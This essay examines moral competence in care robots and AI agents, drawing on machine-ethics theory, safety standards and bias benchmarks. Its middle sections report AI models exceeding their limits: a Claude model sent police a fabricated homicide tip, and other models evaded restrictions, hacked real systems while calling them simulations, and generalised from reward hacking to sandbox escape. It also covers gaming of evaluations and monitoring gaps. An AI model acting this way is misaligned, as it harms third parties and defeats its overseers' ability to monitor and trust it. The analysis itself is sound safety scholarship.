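# Moral Competence in Social Robots and Other AI Systems

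## Robots and AI agents that act among people

Moral competence is the set of capacities that lets an agent hold norms, judge and act by them, and discuss them with others. People acquire it as they grow up, some more fully than others. Since the 2000s, philosophers, psychologists and engineers have asked whether machines that work among people need it too, and how to build it or check for it. These questions apply to household and care robots and to software that acts on someone's behalf. They mostly concern everyday conduct rather than emergencies.

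The ALMI robot, a care robot named after a research project, is designed to help a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. It is a TIAGo, a mobile robot made by PAL Robotics, with a wheeled base about half a metre across, a torso that rises to 140 cm, a head with a 3D camera, and one arm that can lift 3 kg. According to the University of Toronto's *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)*, the robot talks the user through preparing a meal step by step, hands over ingredients and utensils, and reminds the user where to find things it cannot reach. It tracks the cooking and repeats instructions if necessary. If a phone call interrupts the work or the lights go out, it fixes what it can and otherwise raises an alert.

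*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a second task, in which the robot calls emergency support if it detects the user lying on the floor or if there is a fire. The project team chose both tasks with potential users and their carers at the ACE Alzheimer Center Barcelona, a large Spanish care provider. The work was done at prototype scale. PAL Robotics' *Project ALMI pilots* records that the project, funded by the Lloyd's Register Foundation, has since finished. The fall in the project's demonstration video was simulated.

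Reminding someone to boil water for pasta can raise a moral question. If the timer in the robot's software reaches one o'clock, lunchtime, while the user is on the phone to her sister, the robot has a reason to interrupt, because a missed meal matters for someone with a failing memory. It also has a reason to let an adult finish her conversation. Later research on the robot's norms added a check on whether the user is busy with something the robot should not interrupt, and a way to postpone the reminder. These additions don't settle how many times the robot may postpone it, or when repeated reminders become nagging.

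The robot needs some way of observing the user to notice a fall, but Calinescu and colleagues point out that the mere presence of a camera raises privacy concerns for both the user and bystanders. The camera also records a neighbour who drops by and never agreed to it. Without the camera, though, a fall would go unnoticed. The robot also keeps a long-term store of where household items are, so that it can find the pan. Over some months, this store becomes a fairly good record of how a person lives.

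Calinescu and colleagues hold that a care robot should normally ask the user's consent before it calls a human operator for extra help. After a fall, the user may refuse because she is embarrassed or knows she is fine, and her autonomy then conflicts with her safety. They also hold that a robot able to recognise that a patient is unwell should have some way of getting help, so designers cannot avoid the problem by building a robot that only observes. The researchers have written rules with exceptions for several of these cases, dozens of which a human carer settles in a shift, mostly without noticing.

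### Four terms

A *social robot* is a robot whose work is largely dealing with people, such as a care, teaching or household robot. In *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014), the psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz similarly define social robots as those that collaborate with, look after or help humans. A welding arm behind a factory fence is not a social robot. A robot vacuum cleaner is a borderline case, since it works in a home but hardly deals with anyone there.

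An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, in software or through a robot body, rather than only answering questions. A chatbot is an agent if it logs in and cancels a subscription for a user, but not if it only explains how to cancel. The ALMI robot is both a social robot and an AI agent, but a system can be one without the other. For example, a social robot steered by remote control is not an AI agent, because a person chooses its actions.

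A *norm* is a group's shared standard for which behaviour is acceptable. Calinescu and colleagues work with social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Some are written into law, while others, such as not talking over someone's phone call, are unwritten and may differ between households.

A *sanction* is any response that marks a norm violation, from a frown or silence to exclusion or legal punishment. If the robot interrupts the phone call and the user waves it away, the wave is a sanction. So is the family's decision to send the robot back. The robot presumably does not mind, but the wave still provides information about where the norm lies.

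### How these machines choose their actions

The oldest method is to write rules. A programmer, ideally working with a nurse and a lawyer, specifies what the robot should do in a given situation and when to make an exception. For example, a rule might tell the robot to notify the user at mealtime unless she is busy. Anyone can read and debate such a rule in advance. But in a situation nobody foresaw, the robot may have no rule, or one that makes no sense.

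In reinforcement learning, designers specify a score rather than the behaviour itself. The machine tries out actions, often in a simulator first, and earns points for results the designers want. Training then makes high-scoring actions more likely. After enough rounds, the machine has a policy, a mapping from situations to actions, which no person wrote and which can be very hard to interpret. Suppose the designers reward a kitchen robot for every meal the user finishes. The robot may learn to bring things in a sensible order, but it may also learn to pester the user, because pestering can get meals finished and the score does not account for the user's patience. A related method trains the machine to imitate recordings of people doing the task, and needs no such score.

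The newest method uses a language model, an AI model trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language, to plan the machine's actions. Engineers describe the goal, the sensor readings and the available actions in text. The model produces a next step, other software carries it out, and the result is fed back to the model as text. This repeats until the task is done. Because people have written so much about everyday life, the model can produce a passable response to situations that no rule covers. However, nobody can inspect its norms as they would inspect a written rule. The norms come partly from training and partly from any instructions the operator has added, and a small change in wording can produce a different plan.

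Real machines often combine these methods. For the ALMI robot, Calinescu and colleagues propose adding written rules to learned behaviour. Engineers label situations in the training data as complying with the norms or not. While the robot runs, separate software checks its decisions against the rules and blocks any action that breaks one.

### Machine ethics and Moor's four kinds of agent

Machine ethics, the study of how machines themselves should behave, took shape as a field in the 2000s. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) began *Why Machine Ethics?* with the philosopher Philippa Foot's runaway trolley, which will kill five workers unless the driver steers it towards one, and asked what a computer or robot would do in the driver's place. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) based their argument on what machines already did and were expected to do soon. They cited, among other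 evidence, a South Korean effort involving more than 30 companies and 1,000 scientists to put a robot in every home by 2010, a goal that was not met.

The field still uses the classification developed by James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College. Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical agent in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006) and explained them again for general readers, with everyday examples, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

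An *ethical-impact agent* is any agent whose actions do people good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it. A digital watch is one if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design. Moor's example is the cash machine, which must pay out the right amount, checks that the funds are there and often limits daily withdrawals. Its engineers did the moral reasoning, and the machine only carries out what they designed. A machine can also be an implicit *un*ethical agent, such as a computer that sends spam because it has a virus.

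An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor says such an agent acts from ethics, not merely according to ethics. In 2009 his only examples were fictional, such as Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act. A *full ethical agent* also makes ethical judgements, but has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something) as well. Normal adult humans are the standard example, and nobody has shown that any machine is a full ethical agent.

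With only a fall detector and an alarm, the ALMI robot would belong in the same category as the cash machine. It comes closer to being an explicit ethical agent when it has rules that mention the user's assent and checks them before calling anyone. It still falls short because people find and resolve conflicts between its rules before it runs. A robot fits Moor's description better if its language model weighs a user's refusal against a suspected broken hip on the spot and gives reasons, even if it weighs them badly.

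Moor thought the explicit agent was the right goal, and answered the worry about consciousness by pointing to chess programs, which play well without awareness or free will because they receive the relevant information and process it well. The comparison is weaker than it looks because chess has an agreed test of who won, while people disagree about what the ALMI robot should do when a user on the floor says no. Moor saw that humans disagree, and for that reason preferred to judge a robot by the justifications it could offer, area by area. He took most seriously the objection that computers lacked common sense and did badly in open, unpredictable settings, though language models have since weakened that objection a good deal. The roboticist Alan Winfield calls the gap between explicit and full ethical agents huge (Winfield, in *how ethical is your ethical robot*), and adds that this may be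 a good thing, given what full ethical agents would mean for society.

Moor makes a remark that also fits the ALMI kitchen. He says that a robot may be competent to decide what a person should have for her next meal, but she may still, with good reason, want to decide for herself.

In 2014 Malle and Scheutz widened the demand, proposing that every social robot must have moral competence, whether it hands over pasta or drives a car. They modelled this competence on the human kind, which includes norms, the words for them, moral judgement, moral action and moral communication. The interrupted phone call suggests that even a robot that only fetches and reminds needs more than good implicit design, though it does not prove this. Whether the robot should interrupt depends on who is calling, how long ago the user last ate and how she took the interruption yesterday, and the robot must decide without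 consulting its designer.

### In homes, care and public places in 2026

The available counts cover more than social robots. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, counts service robots, which include any robot that does useful tasks for people or equipment outside industrial production. IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) reports that suppliers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than the year before. Close to half of them move goods. The federation's full press release, in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), ranks hospitality robots second. Most of these guide visitors, give information in public places or let someone take part remotely through a screen. Consumer robots, mostly household machines, came to almost 34.2 million. The figures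 cover a sample of 238 suppliers and are not projected to the whole industry.

Full-size humanoids were a tiny part of the market, about 7,000 units, and the federation notes that most current applications are specialised and often need a human at the controls. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reports that this is true of NEO, a humanoid that 1X already sells to households for $20,000 and that an operator controls through a virtual-reality headset. The buyer has a stranger working remotely in their home, so being watched is a greater concern than with the ALMI robot. Autonomy is improving, however. Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) reports that humanoids from the Californian company Figure tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes that were new to them. They completed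 the whole task in 56% of trials, against 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour.

Care homes have gone further with machines that mainly talk. Social robots are now a fixed part of some German homes, where they chat with residents and remind them to take their medicine (Euronews, *Emma und Willi*, 2026). Li, Chen and Yu watched robots at a nursing home in Shenzhen lead residents through tai chi, recite a poem and play Chinese chess (*How large is China's companion robot market?*, 2026).

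Robbie, a robot in the home of Brian and Brenda Marquis in Durham, New Hampshire, may be the closest equivalent to the ALMI robot in daily use. It is a Stretch 4, a wheeled robot that some people have likened to a coat rack, and a University of New Hampshire laboratory runs the trial. Brian Marquis has dementia and a brain injury from a car crash. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes how the robot rolls out several times a day to prompt him to eat, drink or exercise. Before a workout, it asks whether he wants to start and waits for a yes or a no. According to the same report, home robots that are both helpful and lifelike are still mostly unrealistic, and a humanoid could injure a frail person by falling over.

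AI agents without bodies face the same kinds of decisions. Calinescu and colleagues write that developers are building them for healthcare, transport, policing and education, and that some already take part in decisions that change people's lives. Their example is a telehealth chatbot that should adapt the content, tone and volume of what it tells a patient to that patient's culture and disabilities.

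## Why preventing catastrophe is not enough

An emergency stop is the most familiar safeguard against a machine that goes wrong, and in the 2010s several researchers developed versions of it for AI systems that learn. In *The "Big Red Button" Is Too Late*, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) accept that such a stop can work and would keep one as a back-up, but they deny that it can be the centre of AI safety. Their argument starts from ordinary use, where people mostly interact with machines.

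### The argument

In many social settings, people need a machine to behave safely, lawfully and morally for as long as it is in use, even as circumstances change. These are separate standards. A care robot that has never injured anyone may still have told every visitor for a year what medication its user takes. The robot also has to stay consistent while adapting, which is harder than doing either alone. If the user's memory gets worse or her sister moves in, the robot should change how it reminds the user but treat her just as well.

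An emergency stop does little to meet this demand, because it acts only after something has gone badly wrong. It also provides no way to detect the problem. A robot arm swinging at someone's head is easy to notice, but Arnold and Scheutz mention a much harder case, in which a way of distributing resources seems fair on a small scale but leads to dire shortages over the long term. A bystander would have no reason to press the button on any particular day. Stopping can also cause harm, for example if a kitchen robot loses power while holding a pan of boiling water.

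Systems that learn can also drift while in use. Arnold and Scheutz expected most AI systems to be, at best, implicit ethical agents in Moor's sense, with no explicit principles to check their behaviour against. If such a system keeps learning, nothing inside it keeps its new behaviour consistent with the norms it started from. They give the example of a self-learning firewall, a program that screens the data reaching a web server. After an inspector has approved it, the firewall adapts to new kinds of attack and, in the process, develops a tendency to let some harmful data through.

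Arnold and Scheutz conclude that safety must include evaluation for as long as the machine is in use, and accountability for what the evaluation finds. They therefore set design requirements, such as regular tests that the system cannot recognise as tests.

A simpler alternative to repeated evaluation would be to stop the machine from learning once it has passed inspection. Many language models already work roughly this way, since their internal parameters stay fixed while people use them. This removes one source of drift, but developers still regularly replace the model behind a product, operators rewrite its instructions, and the people around it change. A robot that cannot learn at all also cannot adapt as it needs to, because it will keep looking for the pan where the pan used to be. Freezing a system therefore makes it easier to evaluate and may reduce how often the evaluation must be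 repeated, but does not remove the need to repeat it.

### Volkswagen, the pedestrians and the rescue robot

Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test, from signs such as how the accelerator was pressed, and to pollute less during the test. American regulators made the deception public in 2015, years after the first of these cars went on sale. The cars drove well, so drivers had no reason to stop them. The harm was spread thinly over everyone who breathed the exhaust, and the wrong was mainly legal and moral. The case is good evidence that a test whose form and timing are known can reveal very little about ordinary use.

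It is weaker evidence about learning systems, because people put the cheat there on purpose rather than the software drifting into it. Arnold and Scheutz worried that a learning system might arrive at the same trick without anyone's help. In 2018 this was mostly speculation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers posed by the company's Claude language models, lists among the report's limitations that the models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes.

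The second example is a self-driving car that unlearns how to recognise pedestrians who are waiting to cross. Nobody has cheated, and the passengers notice nothing, since driving past a waiting pedestrian feels the same as driving down an empty street. The first clear sign could be a collision, and by then a stop button is useless. A competent manufacturer would probably catch the fault by testing every update on a standard set of street scenes, but such testing is the continuing evaluation that Arnold and Scheutz ask for.

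Arnold and Scheutz describe a rescue robot that searches for survivors after a disaster such as an earthquake. Its objective is to report the location of as many wounded people as possible. Over time, it learns that healthy people add nothing to its score, but that wounding one gives it another person to report. Arnold and Scheutz note that planning systems of the time could easily produce this kind of behaviour. A supervisor who tracked only the number of reports would think the robot was improving.

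This example is the least typical of the three. A robot that attacks earthquake survivors is close to what most people would call a catastrophe, and a stop button would help a lot once somebody found out. The fault was also in its reward from the start, and learning only revealed it. The kitchen robot that pesters its user into finishing meals has the same fault, but nobody would press an emergency button to stop it.

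### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Late in the evening of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model that Anthropic sells to businesses and developers, sent the Philadelphia Police Department a tip about a real, unsolved murder. It used the form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the department collects information about open homicide cases. Nobody had asked it to contact the police. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model had to think up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and then perform them, and one of the pages was about a killing.

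Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces the tip's wording. The tip began "I may have information regarding this case", recalled someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. The page contained no description of a perpetrator. Anthropic had told the model not to log in anywhere, open accounts, give out personal data, buy anything, or send anything destructive. The company acknowledged that these instructions did not rule out submitting a form.

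Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police first heard of it nine days later, on 7 October, when the company notified them. They then found the tip in the website's records and confirmed that it had been marked as spam and never passed on, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). In a statement, the department reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers" and called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

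Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, groups the cases the company had found into four kinds. Claude models had submitted sensitive forms, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on their own tool for fetching pages. The company judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the cases significantly less severe than the hacking incidents it had disclosed in July and September. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour, and said it was changing its training.

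The company attributed most of the cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. This explanation fits the evaded fees well but the Philadelphia tip rather badly, because nothing had blocked the model there. The model had to find something to do on a page, and the page had a form. A person given the same job would probably have seen what the page was about and moved on to the next one.

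### Which standard the tip broke

Nobody was injured, and no detective wasted time on a nonexistent witness. That depended on a spam filter at the police department, which Anthropic did not control. Even without the filter, the harm would probably have been some wasted hours and perhaps a family's brief false hope, far less than a catastrophe.

The model may not even have broken its instructions. If "destructive" covers only actions such as deleting records, the tip complied with everything on the list, though a wider reading would include false evidence in a murder inquiry. The people who wrote the list presumably would have forbidden the tip if they had thought of it, but no list of this kind can cover every page on the internet.

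Pennsylvania makes it an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime when you know you have none. A human who typed the same words would have been in trouble, but it is much less clear how such a law applies to a machine, or to a company that did not know what its machine was doing.

The clearest violation was of the unwritten norm against falsely claiming to have seen something relevant to a killing. Almost every adult holds this norm, and an employer would not think to mention it to a temporary worker. The model's training text must have contained many expressions of it, but whatever the model absorbed from them did not affect what it did on that page.

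The police, however, used their strongest word to describe Anthropic's delay. Their complaint assumes that whoever deploys a machine among other people should find out reasonably soon what it has done and tell those affected, and that standard applies to Anthropic. In late August, before it had found the tip, the company described a weakness that helps explain the delay. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them in real time, but for the rest it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of the records.

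The incident strongly supports what Arnold and Scheutz wrote about detection. A stop button would have made no difference, since submitting a form takes a moment and nobody was watching. The incident does not support their point about drift, because the model had reached a page that its developers had not foreseen, and there is no sign that it had changed since its release.

### Objections to the argument

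One objection is that catastrophes are so much worse than everyday wrongs that they deserve nearly all the attention. Suppose that one catastrophe is as bad as a million false tips. A measure that lowers its probability by one in 100,000 is then worth as much as preventing ten false tips. An agent with millions of users could easily produce ten such wrongs in a day, so on these figures everyday conduct deserves a good deal of attention. But if the catastrophe is the death of most of humanity, a million is far too low, and the objection is much stronger.

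The strength of the case for putting the worst outcomes first also depends on the machine. The ALMI robot, with its single light arm, cannot cause a catastrophe of that sort, and nearly everything that can go wrong with it is an everyday problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), however, records that its far more capable model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a British government security test. It is reasonable to put the worst outcomes first for a system like this. Arnold and Scheutz can accept that, since they claim only that preventing catastrophe is not enough, which leaves open how a developer should divide its budget.

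A second objection, which is largely right, is that nobody ever offered stop mechanisms as a complete ethics. Arnold and Scheutz were responding to Mark Riedl, and to Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on the limited technical problem of how to interrupt a learning system without the system learning to prevent the interruption. A solution to that problem is useful even if it doesn't address manners or privacy. The criticism "too late" is therefore a little unfair to those researchers, but it is fairer to any developer or regulator who treats a working off switch as sufficient evidence of safety. Even a limited mechanism depends on someone noticing that it should be used, which took Anthropic 72 days in the Philadelphia case.

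The third objection is that good everyday conduct does not show that a system is safe when the stakes are high, so a programme of everyday evaluation could create false confidence. A recent outside review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, gives this objection some support. METR examined the part of Anthropic's August 2026 report that rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the previous rating was "very low".

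In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the best guess of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

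Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied partly on limited model capabilities, which offer less support as models become more capable.

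If the reviewers are right, a model could be polite, honest and helpful in a million conversations and still be safe at high stakes mostly because it cannot yet do great damage. The false tip is an example of the reverse, because a Claude model invented evidence for the police in the same summer that outside experts thought catastrophe unlikely. The two kinds of safety therefore need separate evidence. Arnold and Scheutz do not dispute this, and they say that passing one of their own proposed tests does not guarantee that a system is still ethical. They claim that preventing catastrophe is not enough for everyday safety, and that claim does not depend on whether everyday conduct is evidence about catastrophe.

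### Everyday failures as evidence about rare ones

A system's everyday conduct is some evidence of its risk of catastrophe, but a clean record is weaker evidence than one might hope. If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. After a million faultless runs, the true rate could still be nearly three in a million, or almost 3,000 failures over a billion uses. This bound also assumes that dangerous situations resemble the ones already tried, which is usually untrue and even less likely to hold if the system can detect a test.

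We can learn more from failures than from a clean record, provided that small and large failures have a common cause. In September 2026 Anthropic analysed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. In the worst, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described all this as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

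Anthropic traced the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and to recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described milder forms of both before. Claude Fable 5 had rationalised price-fixing in a business exercise after calling the practice unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials.

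In advance, however, Anthropic could learn from the earlier lapses what sort of thing might go wrong, but very little about how serious it could become. Anthropic reports that its audits before release gave no sign of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. One of the four incidents happened in January and came to light only in August, so slow detection is not confined to trivial cases.

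An experiment that Anthropic described in August provides stronger evidence for a common cause. Researchers trained a large model on 80 real training tasks that models had cheated on, or could have cheated on. In simulated tests afterwards, the model broke out of its confined environment, attacked outside systems and gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several publicly released models, did not go nearly as far in the same security simulations. Training on tasks that allowed cheating, a very ordinary failure, therefore led to conduct that would be catastrophic outside a simulation. However, the researchers concentrated the faulty tasks on purpose, so the experiment does not measure how much harm a few of them would do in normal training.

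It is not yet known whether the Philadelphia tip has the same cause as the hacking incidents. If the model produced the tip because it did not register that real people were behind the form, the tip is a minor example of the same serious recklessness. If the cause was a vague instruction, a clearer one would fix the problem, and the tip is weak evidence of how the model would behave at higher stakes. Anthropic could test this by running the model again on similar pages, clarifying the instructions in some runs and making it more obvious in others that the case is real.

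## Safe, legal and moral as separate standards

The false tip to the Philadelphia police injured nobody, may or may not have broken the law, and was clearly wrong. Safety, legality and morality are separate standards, and a machine can meet one while failing the others.

### Three definitions

In the engineers' sense, a machine is *safe* if the risk of harm from using it is acceptable for a stated purpose and setting. A kitchen robot may be safe around a healthy adult but not around a toddler. No machine is free of risk, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. In the nuclear, defence and car industries, companies have long had to present a safety case, which *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "acceptably safe to operate in a given context".

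Physical safety concerns injury and, in most engineering standards, damage to property. Psychological safety concerns fear, distress and humiliation. A robot that rolls up silently behind its user at night may make her afraid to leave her bedroom, even if it never touches her. Feeling safe is different from both, since a user can feel at ease with a robot that is about to drop a pan.

An action is *legal* if the law in force where it happens permits it. Legal duties fall on people and companies, so a robot's action is legal only in the sense that the law would permit a person to do it, or permits the owner to have it done.

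An action is *moral* if someone could justify it to the people it affects, with reasons that would hold even without a law or penalty behind them. Philosophers disagree about what those reasons are, though most everyday cases don't depend on the answer. A group's norms are usually a good guide, but some groups have held cruel norms, so following them doesn't guarantee that an action is moral.

A single test is unlikely to settle questions of safety, legality and morality. Safety is a matter of degree and describes a system over many uses. Legality is usually a yes-or-no question about a single act, while moral judgement also depends on why and how the act was done.

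### What ISO 13482 requires

The main safety standard for care robots is ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots. It requires manufacturers to identify hazards, remove them by design where they can, add protective measures for the rest, and warn users about any remaining risk. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, a second edition has reached its final draft and will replace the 2014 edition, but it was still awaiting approval in mid-2026. The new edition extends the scope to service robots in commercial use and excludes industrial and medical applications.

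Both editions base their requirements on the conditions for physical contact between robots and people. That makes sense for a robot that hands people objects, but it leaves out a lot. A robot could meet every requirement on contact and still reveal its user's diagnosis to a visitor. The 2014 edition does list stress among its hazards, but *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) calls current standards too narrow and hardware-focused, and argues that they should also cover psychological and social dimensions.

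### Safety, security and value alignment

The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf objected to the way AI developers use the word "safety". *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes safety from security and value alignment. As *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) summarises the distinction, safety means preventing a system from harming its environment, security means protecting the system from harm that its environment causes, and value alignment means that the system meets its intended goals.

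If a stranger takes over a care robot's camera, that is a security failure, and it may well lead to a safety failure. Value alignment does not guarantee safety because, as Khlaaf (2023) pointed out in a thread about the paper, the intended goal can itself cause harm. For example, Volkswagen's emissions software was aligned in Khlaaf's sense, since it did exactly what its engineers intended, but it still caused harm.

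Many AI researchers use "alignment" more broadly, to mean agreement with human values. A system aligned in that sense would presumably avoid needless harm, so Khlaaf's objection has less force against it. The objection still applies to developers who call a robot safe because they have shown that it does what its makers want.

### Four cases

A woman asks her care robot whether an old friend has called. He has, but the robot says no because her son, who finds the friend tiresome, told it to. The lie injures nobody, and she never finds out, so it doesn't distress her. A private lie like this is legal in most places. It is still wrong, because it deceives her about her own life and may end the friendship.

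Suppose a visitor has a severe asthma attack in the same kitchen, and the robot brings him the user's prescription inhaler. Many countries forbid supplying a prescription medicine to someone it was not prescribed for. A court might well excuse the act as a necessity, which would bring the law closer to morality, but a robot that applied the prohibition without exception would leave the visitor struggling to breathe.

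A robot can also be physically safe but discriminatory. Azeem and colleagues asked language models how much distance a robot should expect different people to want from it. GPT-3.5 chose the greatest distance only for an autistic person. Keeping further away lowers the risk of a collision, so this behavior would pass a test of physical safety, but the person the robot avoids may still object to it.

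In the last case, a child breaks a leg far from help, with only a robot nearby. Carrying the child to a doctor will hurt, perhaps a lot, but it is right if nobody can come instead. A rule against causing pain would forbid it. The engineers' definition of safety works better here because it is based on comparing risks, and leaving the child there is also risky. But the robot's designers may never have assessed whether it can carry people safely. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), an earlier draft of the new edition of ISO 13482, contains no requirements for transporting people. The right action could therefore be one that the manufacturer has never shown to be safe.

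### A study in which every model failed

Azeem, Hundt, Masoumeh Mansouri and Martim Brandão tested language models against more than one of these standards in their 2025 study in the *International Journal of Social Robotics* (King's College London, *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*, 2025).

To test for discrimination, the researchers used a common method of robot planning. They gave a model an unfinished sentence, such as a cleaning robot's guess about whether a room will be clean, acceptable or dirty, and compared the probabilities of the possible endings. The robot takes the option with the highest probability given the instruction. The researchers wrote 16 such tasks, including choosing a facial expression, rating security risks, setting rescue priorities and deciding whom to ask to cook. They varied the gender, ethnicity, nationality,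 religion, disability or age of the person described.

The models were GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) and Mistral 7B. GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to people described as "mute" or "gypsy". Mistral 7B chose disgust as the robot's expression on seeing an Iraqi, Christian, Muslim or Jewish person. For cooking dinner, GPT-3.5 favored the non-disabled person by an average of 67 percentage points. It also predicted that a "gypsy" person's room would be dirty but not a Romani person's, so its output depended on the wording as well as the group. However, both models gave low rescue priority to white and able-bodied people.

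In these prompts, the researchers deliberately gave a model little information besides the personal characteristic, to see what would happen if designers allowed such information into a robot's input. The results are therefore good evidence that the biases exist, but weaker evidence of how often they would appear in a robot that also had other information about the person, such as whether they can cook.

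To assess safety, they tested four chatbots available in December 2023 on 31 harmful tasks, from theft to blackmail, and on some ordinary ones. They asked the chatbots how feasible each task was and, in one version of the prompt, whether it was acceptable. Four of the harmful tasks, such as sorting people at a door into criminals and others, were also impossible to do properly. They counted a model as unsafe if it failed any criterion even once.

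| Number of failures | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Copilot (GPT-4) | Gemini | HuggingChat (Llama 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful task rated acceptable | 8 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Harmful task rated feasible | 17 | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| Impossible task rated feasible | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

All four models accepted an instruction to take away people's mobility aids, such as wheelchairs. They all rejected a task labelled as sexual predation, but ChatGPT and HuggingChat agreed to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes, a task that described such predation without using the label.

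The acceptability counts are the most informative. The counts for feasible harmful tasks come from the version of the prompt that asked only how difficult a task was, so truthfully answering that poisoning someone is feasible counted as a failure. The researchers ran each prompt only once per version, and no robot physically carried out the tasks. They defend the zero-failure rule by comparison with aircraft, which nobody should fly if a critical part fails in the first few tests. The rule is reasonable for deciding whether to deploy a robot, but it does not distinguish one failure from ten.

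The models are about three years old and several generations out of date, so the study is weak evidence of how a current model would score.

### Newer tests of models that control robots

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether models understand physical danger. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues introduced the second version in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). ASIMOV-2.0 covers injury risks, video of developing hazards, and the limits of a particular robot's body, such as how much it can lift. Models did worse with images and video than with text. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, all major models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had violation rates of at least 30% on tasks that combined bodily limits, physics and images.

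In July 2026 the company added ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a model will refuse unsafe commands to the robot's motor software, predict whether a task is possible, and ask a human when it is unsure (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the company's new planning model beats its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. Yet its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), forbids using the model in healthcare or wherever a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone, which seems to rule out much of the ALMI robot's job.

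In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that models can recognise a danger without avoiding it. They built 91 hazardous household scenes in a simulator, such as one where a robot is told to close a microwave while a cat is in the way of the door. When asked, ten of twelve models rated more than 87% of the instructions risky. When the same models controlled the robot, only Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon refused in more than 70% of runs. Across all twelve, 37% of runs ended in harm, meaning the simulator reached a state the researchers had defined as dangerous.

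The models did worst on an ordinary kind of care task. When told to put a closed bottle of medicine or cleaner next to food, or within reach of a baby or a kitten, they caused harm in 61% of runs and refused in 7%. In about half of all harmful runs, the model's written comments never mentioned the victim or the hazard. Reminding the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced harm from 37% to 30%.

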